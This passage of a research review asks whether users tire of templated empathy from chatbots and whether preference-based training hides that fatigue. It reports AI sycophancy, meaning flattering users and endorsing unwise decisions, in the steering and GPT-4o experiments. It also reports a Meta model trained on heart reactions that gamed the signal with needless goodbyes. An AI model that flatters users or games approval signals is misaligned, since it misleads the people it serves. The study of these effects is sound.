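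Half of the participants had a chatbot with a memory: another model summarised their earlier conversations, and the chatbot received the summaries and an instruction to use them. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the version without one. Yet memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. Gueorguieva and colleagues had suggested that memory might lead a chatbot to depart from its template. If it did so here, that did not noticeably improve the ratings.

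### What else the steering changed

The vector changed many of the model's behaviours at once. On a standard test of sycophancy, the model scored 37% when the researchers steered it strongly away from relationship-seeking and 89% when they steered it strongly towards it. Participants used somewhat weaker settings, but the trend was consistent across the range. People who found the friendly chatbot less engaging over time may have tired of its jokes, flattery or claims to have feelings.

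The friendly versions may not have followed the template more closely than the others. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found does not include personal stories, so a chatbot that claims to have lived through a similar loss departs from it. Kirk and colleagues did not measure the order of supportive moves, so they can't say which of their versions was the most formulaic.

Some of their results suggest habituation. Among people who discussed personal matters, the friendly versions improved mood more than the plain ones, but the benefit declined by 0.12 points a session. Habituation would produce a fall in pleasure without a fall in usefulness, but so could the fading novelty of a joking chatbot.

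Participants had weekends off, which allows a rough test for habituation. If they were habituating, their ratings of engagingness should have partly recovered on Mondays. The researchers fitted straight lines to the twenty sessions, which would hide any such recovery, but the daily ratings could still be checked for it.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less than they used to, most severely in addiction. Kirk and colleagues used the ratings of engagingness and likeability to measure liking. They measured wanting through what they call separation distress, asking participants each week how sad they felt that their conversations were over.

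Separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with those versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may be a reaction to the ending more than a steadily growing attachment. Some of the distress may also have been about the end of a paid study that most participants enjoyed.

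The wish for AI companionship also increased. After the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one, adjusted for their initial answers. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same five versions, and a month later the version's friendliness had made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship.

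At the end of both experiments, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave straight away. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% of those in the month-long experiment did it. Their odds were about twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The researchers did not assign people to the two experiments at random, so part of this difference could come from differences in who signed up for a month of daily conversations.

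People varied a lot around these averages. The table shows the direction in which each person's liking and wanting changed over the month, with all five versions combined.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |

Liking rose for 59% of participants, so most did not tire of the chatbot. Even a very small change counts as a rise or fall, and the figures include people who had the plainer versions. Nearly a quarter wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of policy, it was one more for every 11.

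If people can keep wanting something after they come to like it less, then frequent use is poor evidence that they still value it. Marta might take less comfort than she once did from "it makes sense that you feel this way" and still open the app every evening because it is available when her friends are asleep.

### Whether people come back

People's behavior after an experiment ends may be a better measure of what they want than their stated intentions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 65 people in each group who answered a follow-up four weeks after the study, 40 had kept playing word games (62%), but only 14 had kept using Replika (22%).

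Most people who had talked to a companion every day for three weeks therefore stopped when nobody was paying them. This doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding, because a person's wish for AI companionship can rise by a few points and still be too weak to act on. It also doesn't show that Replika's users had tired of its manner. The word games provide a new puzzle every day and many people already play them, so they are a demanding comparison for Replika. Some participants may also never have liked Replika.

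Using ChatGPT more clearly changed what people said they wanted. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a 28-day experiment with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, either by text or with one of two voices. Shi and colleagues later analysed how these people's preferences had changed.

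The share of participants who said they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 25.4% before the experiment to 31.9% afterwards. The share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Talking to an AI about personal matters seems to have made people keener to do it again. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those who had discussed personal topics and by 9.5 among those who chose their own topics, but it hardly changed among those who had kept to non-personal topics.

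In the text version, 47% of the messages ChatGPT sent to the average participant contained an empathetic response, and 15% validated the participant's feelings. Participants who received more validation were also more likely to want an AI at the end of the experiment. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with nearly double the odds (odds ratio 1.98).

We would expect the opposite if validation had generally put people off within a month. But people who share more problems also receive more validation, and how often participants shared their problems predicted the outcome almost as well (1.91). The association may exist mostly because some participants were already inclined to confide in a chatbot.

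The experiment is less informative about liking. Fang and colleagues asked participants how empathetic they found the chatbot only at the end, so we can't tell whether that opinion had risen or fallen. Daily use stayed steady at about 5.3 minutes, but this is weak evidence of lasting interest because the instructions required five.

The sample also favours people who stayed interested. The researchers analysed fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled. They excluded 644 for missing too many daily conversations and another 101 for using the chatbot too little. Both rules make sense in a study of regular use, but they also remove people who got bored and stopped using the chatbot.

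### Whether people feel better understood

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants each week whether they felt connected to the AI, whether it seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings, and whether it really understood them. The combined score was 10 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. However, it fell by an average of 1.7 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones.

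Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite trend in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 US adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Participants discussed possibly unwise decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over three weeks, they came to feel slightly better understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral versions, though this feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one.

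| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 20 conversations in four weeks | 12 conversations in three weeks |
| Model | Llama 3.1, altered by steering | GPT-4o, with written instructions |
| What varied | Friendliness, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and, as a side effect, sycophancy | Whether the model supported, weighed or challenged the user's views |
| Subject | Personal matters or UK policy | Personal dilemmas |
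| Memory of earlier conversations | Half of participants | None |
| Question about feeling understood | Once a week | After every conversation |
| Trend in feeling understood | Down with all versions | Up with the sycophantic and neutral versions |

The different manipulations can't fully explain why the results conflict. Over time, participants felt less understood even by the plain versions of Llama and more understood even by the neutral version of GPT-4o, so something shared by all participants within each experiment must have affected the trend. Memory is also an unlikely cause, since people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that retained nothing from previous conversations.

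The timing of the questions is a more promising explanation. Kirk and colleagues first asked participants how understood they felt at the end of the first week, after five conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked after one. If that feeling grows during the first few conversations and then slowly declines, Kirk and colleagues' weekly survey would miss the growth, while Ibrahim and colleagues' average trend, which includes the first conversations, could still be upward. Comparing only the later sessions of the two experiments would test this.

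The two questions may also measure different things. Right after a conversation, people can judge whether the chatbot understood the problem they described. At the end of a week, they are more likely to judge the relationship as a whole, and Kirk and colleagues included a question about feeling connected. For example, Marta could feel on Thursday that the chatbot understood her message about the scan, then decide on Friday that it didn't really know her.

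The schedule may also have contributed. Frequent repetition speeds up habituation, and the British participants talked to their chatbot every weekday, while the Americans did so about every other day. Another possible factor is that half of the British participants were debating policy, a task in which the model was meant to argue a case rather than understand them. The experiments also used different models, and GPT-4o may have been better at responding to what people told it.

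The experiments conflict less on other measures. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants' mood after a conversation and their certainty about their views stayed flat or declined slightly, which is close to the British experiment's finding that the boost to mood faded. They report no rating of how engaging or boring the chatbot was, the measure on which the friendly Llama had lost most of its lead. People could feel better understood by a chatbot while also finding it duller.

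### Three weeks of being told you are right

The American experiment also tests validation, one ingredient of the template, more directly than the British one does. Its sycophantic and neutral versions had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, but in the neutral version the model revised each reply to remove any validating or affirming language.

The sycophantic version's lead in feeling understood grew, when it should have shrunk if people had begun to discount the validation. This is fairly good evidence that people don't tire of affirmation over three weeks and twelve conversations. The neutral version probably still restated people's problems and offered advice, so we can't tell from the experiment how people respond to the whole sequence of moves. The sycophantic version also endorsed people's decisions, not just their feelings, and someone who has just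 ended a friendship may enjoy hearing that they were right more than hearing that their sadness is natural.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each trial conversation lasted only three turns, so the result measures a first impression and is less relevant to the effects of repetition.

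The longer experiment also found signs that people were drawn to the sycophantic version. By the end, those using it were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. The shift towards seeking advice from the AI appeared early and then persisted, so it does not seem to have built up gradually with each conversation.

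### Opinions that improved with use

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day, for purposes such as talking through their struggles or trying to befriend the AI. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. After five weeks, the first group's ratings of the AI's empathy had risen by 25.8 percentage points and their attachment to it by 33.

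An increase that large is hard to reconcile with a strong and rapid discount. But much of it may have come early, because participants gave their first ratings at the start of the study, when more than half of them were using AI less than once a week. Shi and colleagues found that five minutes of conversation raised people's opinion of AI support, so a big jump in the first week could outweigh a small decline over the next four. Chandra and colleagues surveyed people weekly, so the perceived-empathy scores from the later weeks could be checked for a decline. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and they may have been the least impressed.

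People who already have an AI companion bring their expectations to a new chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 such people talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no special personality. At first, they saw it differently from their own companion, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. Their opinions of their own companion also strongly predicted what they thought of the new one.

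This suggests that a user's history can affect their reaction as much as the chatbot's wording does. Two people could read the same plain reply in week three differently because of how they see the companions they use at home. It also means that a study of companion users is a poor guide to how newcomers would respond, and that an experiment lasting a few weeks with a new chatbot may partly measure attitudes people formed long before it began.

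The largest of these experiments shows that pleasant conversations don't necessarily do people good. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper from the research network CESifo on 12,365 adults in France. For 28 days, half of them had personal conversations with AI chatbots while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot users rated their conversations as enjoyable, but compared with the other group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

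Fang and colleagues found a slight fall in loneliness over 28 days, but their study had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledged that holidays or the season might explain the change. The French comparison is more reliable on this point. Neither result shows whether people tired of the chatbot's replies, because a person's loneliness score could rise either because they enjoy the chatbot so much that they spend less time with friends or because its comfort has begun to feel hollow.

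### Whether any experiment varied the template

To test whether users discount formulaic empathy, researchers would need to compare chatbots that are equally warm but differ in how closely they follow a template. The table shows what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | When people rated the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | More and less relationship-seeking versions | After every conversation |
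| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions | After every conversation |
| Fang and colleagues | Topics, and text or voice | Perceived empathy at the end |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | Weekly |
| Chandra and colleagues | Emotional use of AI and normal use | Weekly |
| Hwang and colleagues | A generic chatbot and the person's own companion | After every weekly conversation |

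The French experiment likewise compared talking to a chatbot with carrying on as usual. None of these experiments varied the template while keeping warmth constant. The fall in engagingness that Kirk and colleagues measured is consistent with users discounting formulaic empathy, but they could also have liked the friendly chatbot less without noticing any pattern in its replies.

Older chatbots repeated themselves more obviously, and people lost interest in at least one of them. Guingrich and Graziano summarise a 2021 experiment in which Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to get to know a social chatbot called Mitsuku in seven five-minute conversations over three weeks. Participants became less socially attracted to it, confided in it less, and did not see it as a friend by the end. Mitsuku conversed much less well than a modern language model, so people may have been reacting to its mistakes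 as much as to its repetition.

In a 2010 paper, Bickmore and colleagues varied how repetitive an agent's dialogue was. This experiment is closer in principle to the one needed here than a comparison of friendly and formal chatbots. With a modern model, though, varying the wording would not be enough to remove the template.

### An exercise coach with three levels of empathy

Among the studies of modern models, a small trial by Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, came closest to isolating empathic language. They built an exercise coach on GPT-4o that people talked to on WhatsApp about every two days for six weeks. The coach had three versions with the same core content, and each participant switched versions every week.

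The researchers told the first version not to be empathetic and left the second at the model's default behaviour. In the third, a classifier flagged openings for empathy, such as a user criticising themselves, and the software picked a type of response according to how often health professionals had used it in similar cases. When another AI model rated the conversations for empathy, the first version scored clearly lower than the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other.

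The second and third versions therefore offered about the same amount of empathy but differed in how they selected it. Comparing them comes close to testing whether users discount formulaic empathy. But Li and colleagues did not measure whether the third version's replies were any less formulaic, and they could analyse only 13 of the 33 people who started. Average ratings of the three versions did not differ statistically significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people. Participants' intention to follow the coach's advice did improve faster with the third version than with the first.

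Many participants did not notice that the coach's empathy changed from week to week, and some rated the version without empathy as the most empathetic. One said in an interview that they "did not think that it was about empathy". People who overlook whether sympathy is present would probably also overlook the order in which it comes. But these participants were thinking about their step counts, and someone writing about a sick parent may pay more attention to how the chatbot responds.

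Participants did notice other kinds of repetition. They complained that the regular check-ins were repetitive and lacked depth, and several wanted new suggestions as the weeks passed. One asked the chatbot whether it felt "stressed or tired repeating yourself". The coach asked the same three questions at every check-in, including whether the person had done the exercise they had discussed. A repeated question is easier to spot than a repeated sequence of supportive moves, and more annoying because the user has to answer it again.

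Eighteen people did not finish the six weeks. Nine of them had their last conversation with the version without empathy, six with the standard version and three with the third version. A split that uneven could easily arise by chance, so it is only weak evidence that empathy keeps people going. Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's repetitiveness drove some people away. If so, the people who minded the repetition most were missing from the final ratings.

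## How preference data can reward a template and miss a later penalty

The friendly versions of Llama lost most of their lead in engagement over four weeks. Kirk and colleagues concluded that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour. A reward model trained on such preferences would probably make the same error, because the standard method gives it no information about what a person has already read.

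### What the score depends on

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer one reply to the other:

`P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)`

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−d), turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

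Lambert gives the usual measure of error in training as −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). The error is close to zero when the chosen reply scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores much lower. If raters compare the same two kinds of reply many times and choose the first kind in a share p of cases, the error is smallest when the first kind scores ln(p/(1 − p)) higher than the second. A 60% win rate therefore produces a gap of 0.41.

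The reward model scores each reply from the text of the prompt and the reply. The prompt can include earlier turns of the same conversation, but the model has no record of similar replies the reader has seen in other conversations. If Marta and a first-time user typed the same message about a quarrel with a sister, the same reply would get the same score for both, even though Marta had already read two like it that week.

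An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people who have never met the template prefer a templated reply to a plainer one 60% of the time, and this share falls by one percentage point with each further exposure. By the twentieth exposure, the templated reply wins only 41% of the time. What the reward model learns depends on when the developer collects the comparisons:

| Comparisons in the training data | Templated reply wins | Score gap |
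|---|---|---|
| First exposures only | 60% | 0.41 |
| Half first exposures, half spread evenly over the next 19 | 55% | 0.20 |
| All 20 exposures equally | 50.5% | 0.02 |
| Twentieth exposures only | 41% | −0.36 |

A developer who collects only first impressions keeps the full gap of 0.41. Sampling all 20 exposures equally removes most of the error on average, but the reward model then scores the two replies almost equally for everyone. That is wrong for newcomers, who like the template, and for long-standing users, who have come to dislike it.

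The last step of training can turn a modest preference for a template into near-constant use of it. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard mathematical solution, training multiplies the odds of a templated reply over a plain one by e^(gap/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts out writing both kinds equally often. After training, it would use the template about 98% of the time with a gap of 0.41, and about 55% of the time with a gap of 0.02. Real training may stop short of this solution, but the example shows how a model could come to use a template almost always when only 60% of first-time readers preferred it.

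### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has tried training a chatbot on its users' spontaneous approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users can add to a Meta AI reply by pressing and holding it. Users add a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 with a heart, to predict the probability that a reply would receive one.

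This reward model has much the same limitation, although it does not compare pairs and so does not use the Bradley-Terry formula. Its inputs are the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. It could in principle learn that people dislike hearing a phrase twice in one conversation, but not that they are tired of a phrase from last week.

The reward model was very good at the task it was trained for. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions that Meta had observed when it tested that version on users.

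They then trained three new versions from the same Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions (live test) | – | +9.7% | +28% |
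| Average helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is much less certain; its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%.

Han and colleagues report a loss of helpfulness of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Users did not report this loss. A second reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices, measured it by scoring the versions' replies to a fixed set of prompts. Percentages are a poor way to express the loss, because only the differences between such scores are meaningful. If the scores are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the differences of 0.07 for the moderate version and 0.25 for the aggressive one imply that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 52% and 56% of the time.

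The word "bye" became more common because users often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The aggressive version began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

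Here a stock phrase spread because people had liked it in individual replies, and the model then used it where it made no sense. The farewell appeared in only 2.8% of replies, however, whereas the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found fits most of a model's supportive replies. A developer can also easily spot and remove goodbyes in the middle of a conversation, while a reply that restates the problem and then reassures the user looks normal.

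Other changes in the Meta experiment have more to do with comfort. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

In one of the published examples, a user says their day is going badly. The original reply offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. A reply with a higher predicted chance of a heart drops the question, adds that tough times are temporary, and introduces a list of resources. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' scheme, encouragement and information fit the template, but a question breaks it. Rewarding hearts may therefore have pushed the chatbot towards the template, although Han and colleagues did not check for one.

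They also did not report whether the extra hearts lasted, and their averages over every prompt in the test would hide a decline.

### Whether hearts predict that people return

A quick reaction could still be a fair guide to how people will feel later. Before choosing hearts as their signal, Han and colleagues checked whether people's first-day reactions predicted whether they would still be using Meta AI in their second week. People who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of replies had 8% higher odds of still being active (odds ratio 1.08). Thumbs-up clicks had a slightly weaker association (1.05), and thumbs-down clicks were associated with lower odds of staying (0.93).

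This is a point in favour of short-horizon ratings. If people who liked the first replies had usually lost interest in the chatbot within days, the association should have been weak or negative. But the data are observational. The researchers controlled for several differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day, but someone who likes chatbots in general will probably both give more hearts and come back more often. The comparison is also between people, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that earns more hearts keeps more of its users.

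Ten percentage points is a very large difference when replies average one heart per thousand. The aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 points. If the association were entirely causal and held at that scale, the increase would improve the odds of a user returning by about 0.02%, far too little for Meta to detect. The true benefit could be larger, since many satisfied users never click anything. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that the version with 28% more hearts would retain more users.

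Users can also stay active without valuing the replies, as the British experiment showed. Meta's second-week users could include people who find the sympathy stale but return for recipes or pictures.

Han and colleagues suggest using retention or trust as rewards in future, but they warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual replies. Hearts suited the method partly because each one is attached to a particular reply.

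### A preference for typical text

Raters may also favour a familiar kind of reply before any single chatbot has repeated it to them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it contributes to mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving nearly the same answer to a prompt that has many good ones. In the paper's illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time.

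Their explanation draws on the mere exposure effect and on research showing that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. Familiarity would therefore help a conventional reply the first time someone reads it, regardless of its effect by the thirtieth time.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure of how typical a reply is. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants, and recorded how probable each base model found the reply. They then took 6,874 pairs of replies from a dataset called HelpSteer. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, and human raters had given them the same score for correctness. The researchers modelled the rating as

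`score = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)`

and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If raters didn't care how typical a reply was, α would be zero. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, which means it would win about 59% of the time.

Two equally correct replies can still differ in quality, however. The more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who preferred it for that reason would not be biased. In four other datasets, the preferred reply was the more typical one in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs. These comparisons are weaker still, because most of the datasets had no separate correctness ratings to match on. In one of the four datasets, GPT-4 made the judgments.

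Even a small bias like this could have a big effect on what a model writes. In the standard solution for this type of training, α raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If two equally useful replies have base probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the power is 3, the trained model would write the first one 77% of the time. The estimates of α can't be put directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability as an average per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

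It is also unclear whether the empathy template is typical in this sense. Few of the popular Reddit comments that Gueorguieva and colleagues examined fitted their full pattern. A base model trained on such comments might assign a higher probability to a personal story than to a paraphrase followed by validation. Advice columns and counselling guides in the training data may have the opposite effect, but nobody seems to have measured how much probability base models assign to templated replies. Raters could also prefer the template because they like having their feelings acknowledged, rather than because they like familiar text in general.

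Later work suggests that preference data plays a smaller role in making models repetitive. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the stages of training. They had the models write short stories at each stage and used an untrained model from the other family to measure how predictable the stories were. Nearly all of the increase in predictability came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they had learned from any preferences.

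| | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in surprise per token after imitating examples | 9.2% | 24.9% |
| Fall after also learning from preferences | 7.0% | 24.0% |

Both figures are relative to the original base model, so by this measure the preference stage made the stories very slightly less predictable. Another measure did show an effect, since each family's final model scored the preference-stage stories as more familiar than the earlier ones.

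Example answers used in training can pass on the preferences of earlier raters. OpenAI writes that it trains its models on ideal responses by "humans or existing models". If an earlier chatbot learned a template from raters and then wrote examples for its successor, the successor would learn the template before its own preference training began.

Some preference data come from AI judges, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training makes a model prefer predictable stories when it acts as a judge. The estimated shift was less than one percentage point in every trained judge, and the data make a shift of more than about five points unlikely even for the pairs that differed most. Small models judging very short stories differ greatly from a large model judging replies to someone in distress, but the result is evidence against the idea that AI judges inevitably make the problem worse.

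The training examples seem to strongly affect how varied a model's answers are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and found that models trained with the same methods differed in variety depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found some models whose output was more varied than the text they were meant to match. It also points out that where raters favour conventional replies, collecting more of their ratings won't help, because a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce the bias.

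### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

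Meta's experiment similarly added a reward for user approval to rewards for helpfulness and safety. In both cases, the side effects depended on how much weight the new reward had relative to the old ones. Meta compared different weights and judged the moderate one a healthy balance, whereas OpenAI discovered the problem after release.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy. It chose to trust the positive signals from users over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

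OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, but the problem appeared too quickly to suggest that users had gradually tired of how the model spoke. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. More likely, a release to hundreds of millions of people produced conversations that the small trial had not, and users shared the worst of them.

The trial may also have measured the wrong thing. OpenAI concedes that it lacked signals that would have shown how sycophantic the model was. A months-long trial that recorded the same clicks might have looked just as good, because people can enjoy flattery every time. The episode therefore shows that user approval can hide a fault, but it is weak evidence that approval would hide a penalty that grows with exposure.

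OpenAI responded by promising to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure it. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and would hold back a model because of its behaviour even when user trials looked good. Hands-on testing could also help catch a template, since an expert who talks to a model for days can notice a pattern that no single rating would reveal.

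A developer can know that users are dissatisfied without knowing which replies to change. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem. If Marta gives up on the chatbot in her sixth week, she may have read fifty replies, and the training software has no obvious way to divide the blame among them. Clicks are recorded immediately and tied to particular replies, so training tends to optimize for clicks. Asking people for a judgment days or weeks later would record their disappointment, but it would still be hard to trace that disappointment to a particular sentence.

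Anderson and colleagues focus mainly on regret, dependence and false beliefs, and they argue that people may need to hear things they won't enjoy. Tiring of a stock phrase is a milder problem, and users have every reason to report it. A developer who asked them about it would probably get a useful answer, but could be less sure of getting one from someone who has grown dependent on flattery.

### How much the raters have read

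The invented example began with people who had never seen the template. Many paid raters have already seen it many times and may tire of it long before an ordinary user does. If so, preference data would already include the penalty and might even exaggerate it. If all the raters in the example were at their twentieth exposure, they would choose the templated reply only 41% of the time, and training on their choices would steer the model away from a reply that most newcomers prefer.

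The best evidence on how judges change comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote on them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on models that had stayed the same. For more than a year, voters judged these models more harshly month after month, increasingly voting that neither answer was good enough. This happened even when the same voters judged the same pairs of models. Changes in the prompts, in the website and in how it ran the models did not explain the trend.

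When voters did choose between the two answers in 2024, however, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this if rising standards lower r_A and r_B by the same amount, because the difference between them stays the same, and so does the probability of each choice. A dataset that recorded only which answer won would not have shown that people were becoming steadily harder to please.

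The same could happen with sympathy. A user who is tired of everything chatbots say about feelings might rate both candidate replies lower and still choose between them as before. Their fatigue can change the choice only if it lowers their rating of one reply more than the other.

Experience on the site explained only part of the trend. Among voters who could be followed for at least a month, controlling for the number of earlier votes reduced the monthly increase in harshness by about a fifth. New voters also arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers, probably because they had been using better models elsewhere, which raises expectations without any repetition. Most of the change therefore looks different from the fatigue a paid rater might develop, and none of it is specific to emotional support.

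One researcher's experience is closer to what a rater might feel about a stock phrase. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies antithesis, a device that sets two ideas against each other, in papers on language technology. One of its annotators reported that the construction became more annoying as they labelled more examples. The paper links this to sensitisation, the opposite of habituation, in which a response grows stronger with repetition.

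This is one person's impression, formed while deliberately looking for the construction. Annotators can also differ widely. When four people searched the same 151 passages for straw men (misstated opposing views), one found 7 and another found 42. If raters differ as much in their patience with a template, replacing a few of them could change the data more than months of repetition would.

Reading about other people's distress all day could also push raters in the other direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate acknowledgment and unconditional validation, because distress makes people seek comfort and closeness. If so, raters would like the template more the longer they worked on emotional conversations, and the data would reward it more than users do. This is still a hypothesis,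 and testing it would require separating the effect of exposure from changes in the tasks that raters receive.

Raters also do not always follow their own taste. Expert annotators usually work from written guidelines, as Han and colleagues note. If annotators were instructed to reward replies that acknowledge the user's feelings, a rater tired of reading "it makes sense that you feel this way" might still choose the reply that contains it.

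Raters can choose a reply that doesn't follow the template only if they are shown one. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, about 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies matched the full pattern. If a developer drew two of these replies at random, both would follow the template in about 69% of pairs and neither would in about 3%. Raters would have a choice between a templated reply and a different one in only about 28% of pairs. Two replies to the same message are probably more alike than two drawn at random, which would make that share even lower.

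## Measurements over time and their use in training

An experiment that varied only how often a template is repeated could show whether people tire of it. Researchers in other fields have developed most of the methods this experiment would need, and AI researchers have begun to train models on people's later judgments.

### An experiment that varies only repetition

Researchers would first write instructions for five formats of supportive reply. One would be the usual template, and the others might open with a question, put the advice first, begin with information, or suggest another way of seeing the situation. Each person in the templated group would keep one randomly assigned format for every conversation, while each person in the varied group would get a different format from one conversation to the next.

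Both groups' replies have to be equally warm, long and useful, or the study would test those qualities instead. No two formats will match perfectly on all three, but the differences cancel out if the researchers use each format equally often in both groups. Each format will also suit a message badly about as often in one group as in the other, so the groups differ only in how often a person has seen the same format before. The wording would change every time in both groups, so that people could not simply tire of one phrase.

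Another advantage of formats that chatbots rarely use is that all participants start with almost no exposure to them. By contrast, many participants will have read hundreds of chatbot replies before they join, so most of any decline in their liking for the usual template may already have happened.

After each conversation, participants would rate from 0 to 100 how comforting they found the replies. Twenty conversations over four weeks should be feasible, since 89% of participants completed a similar schedule in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

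### What a growing discount would look like

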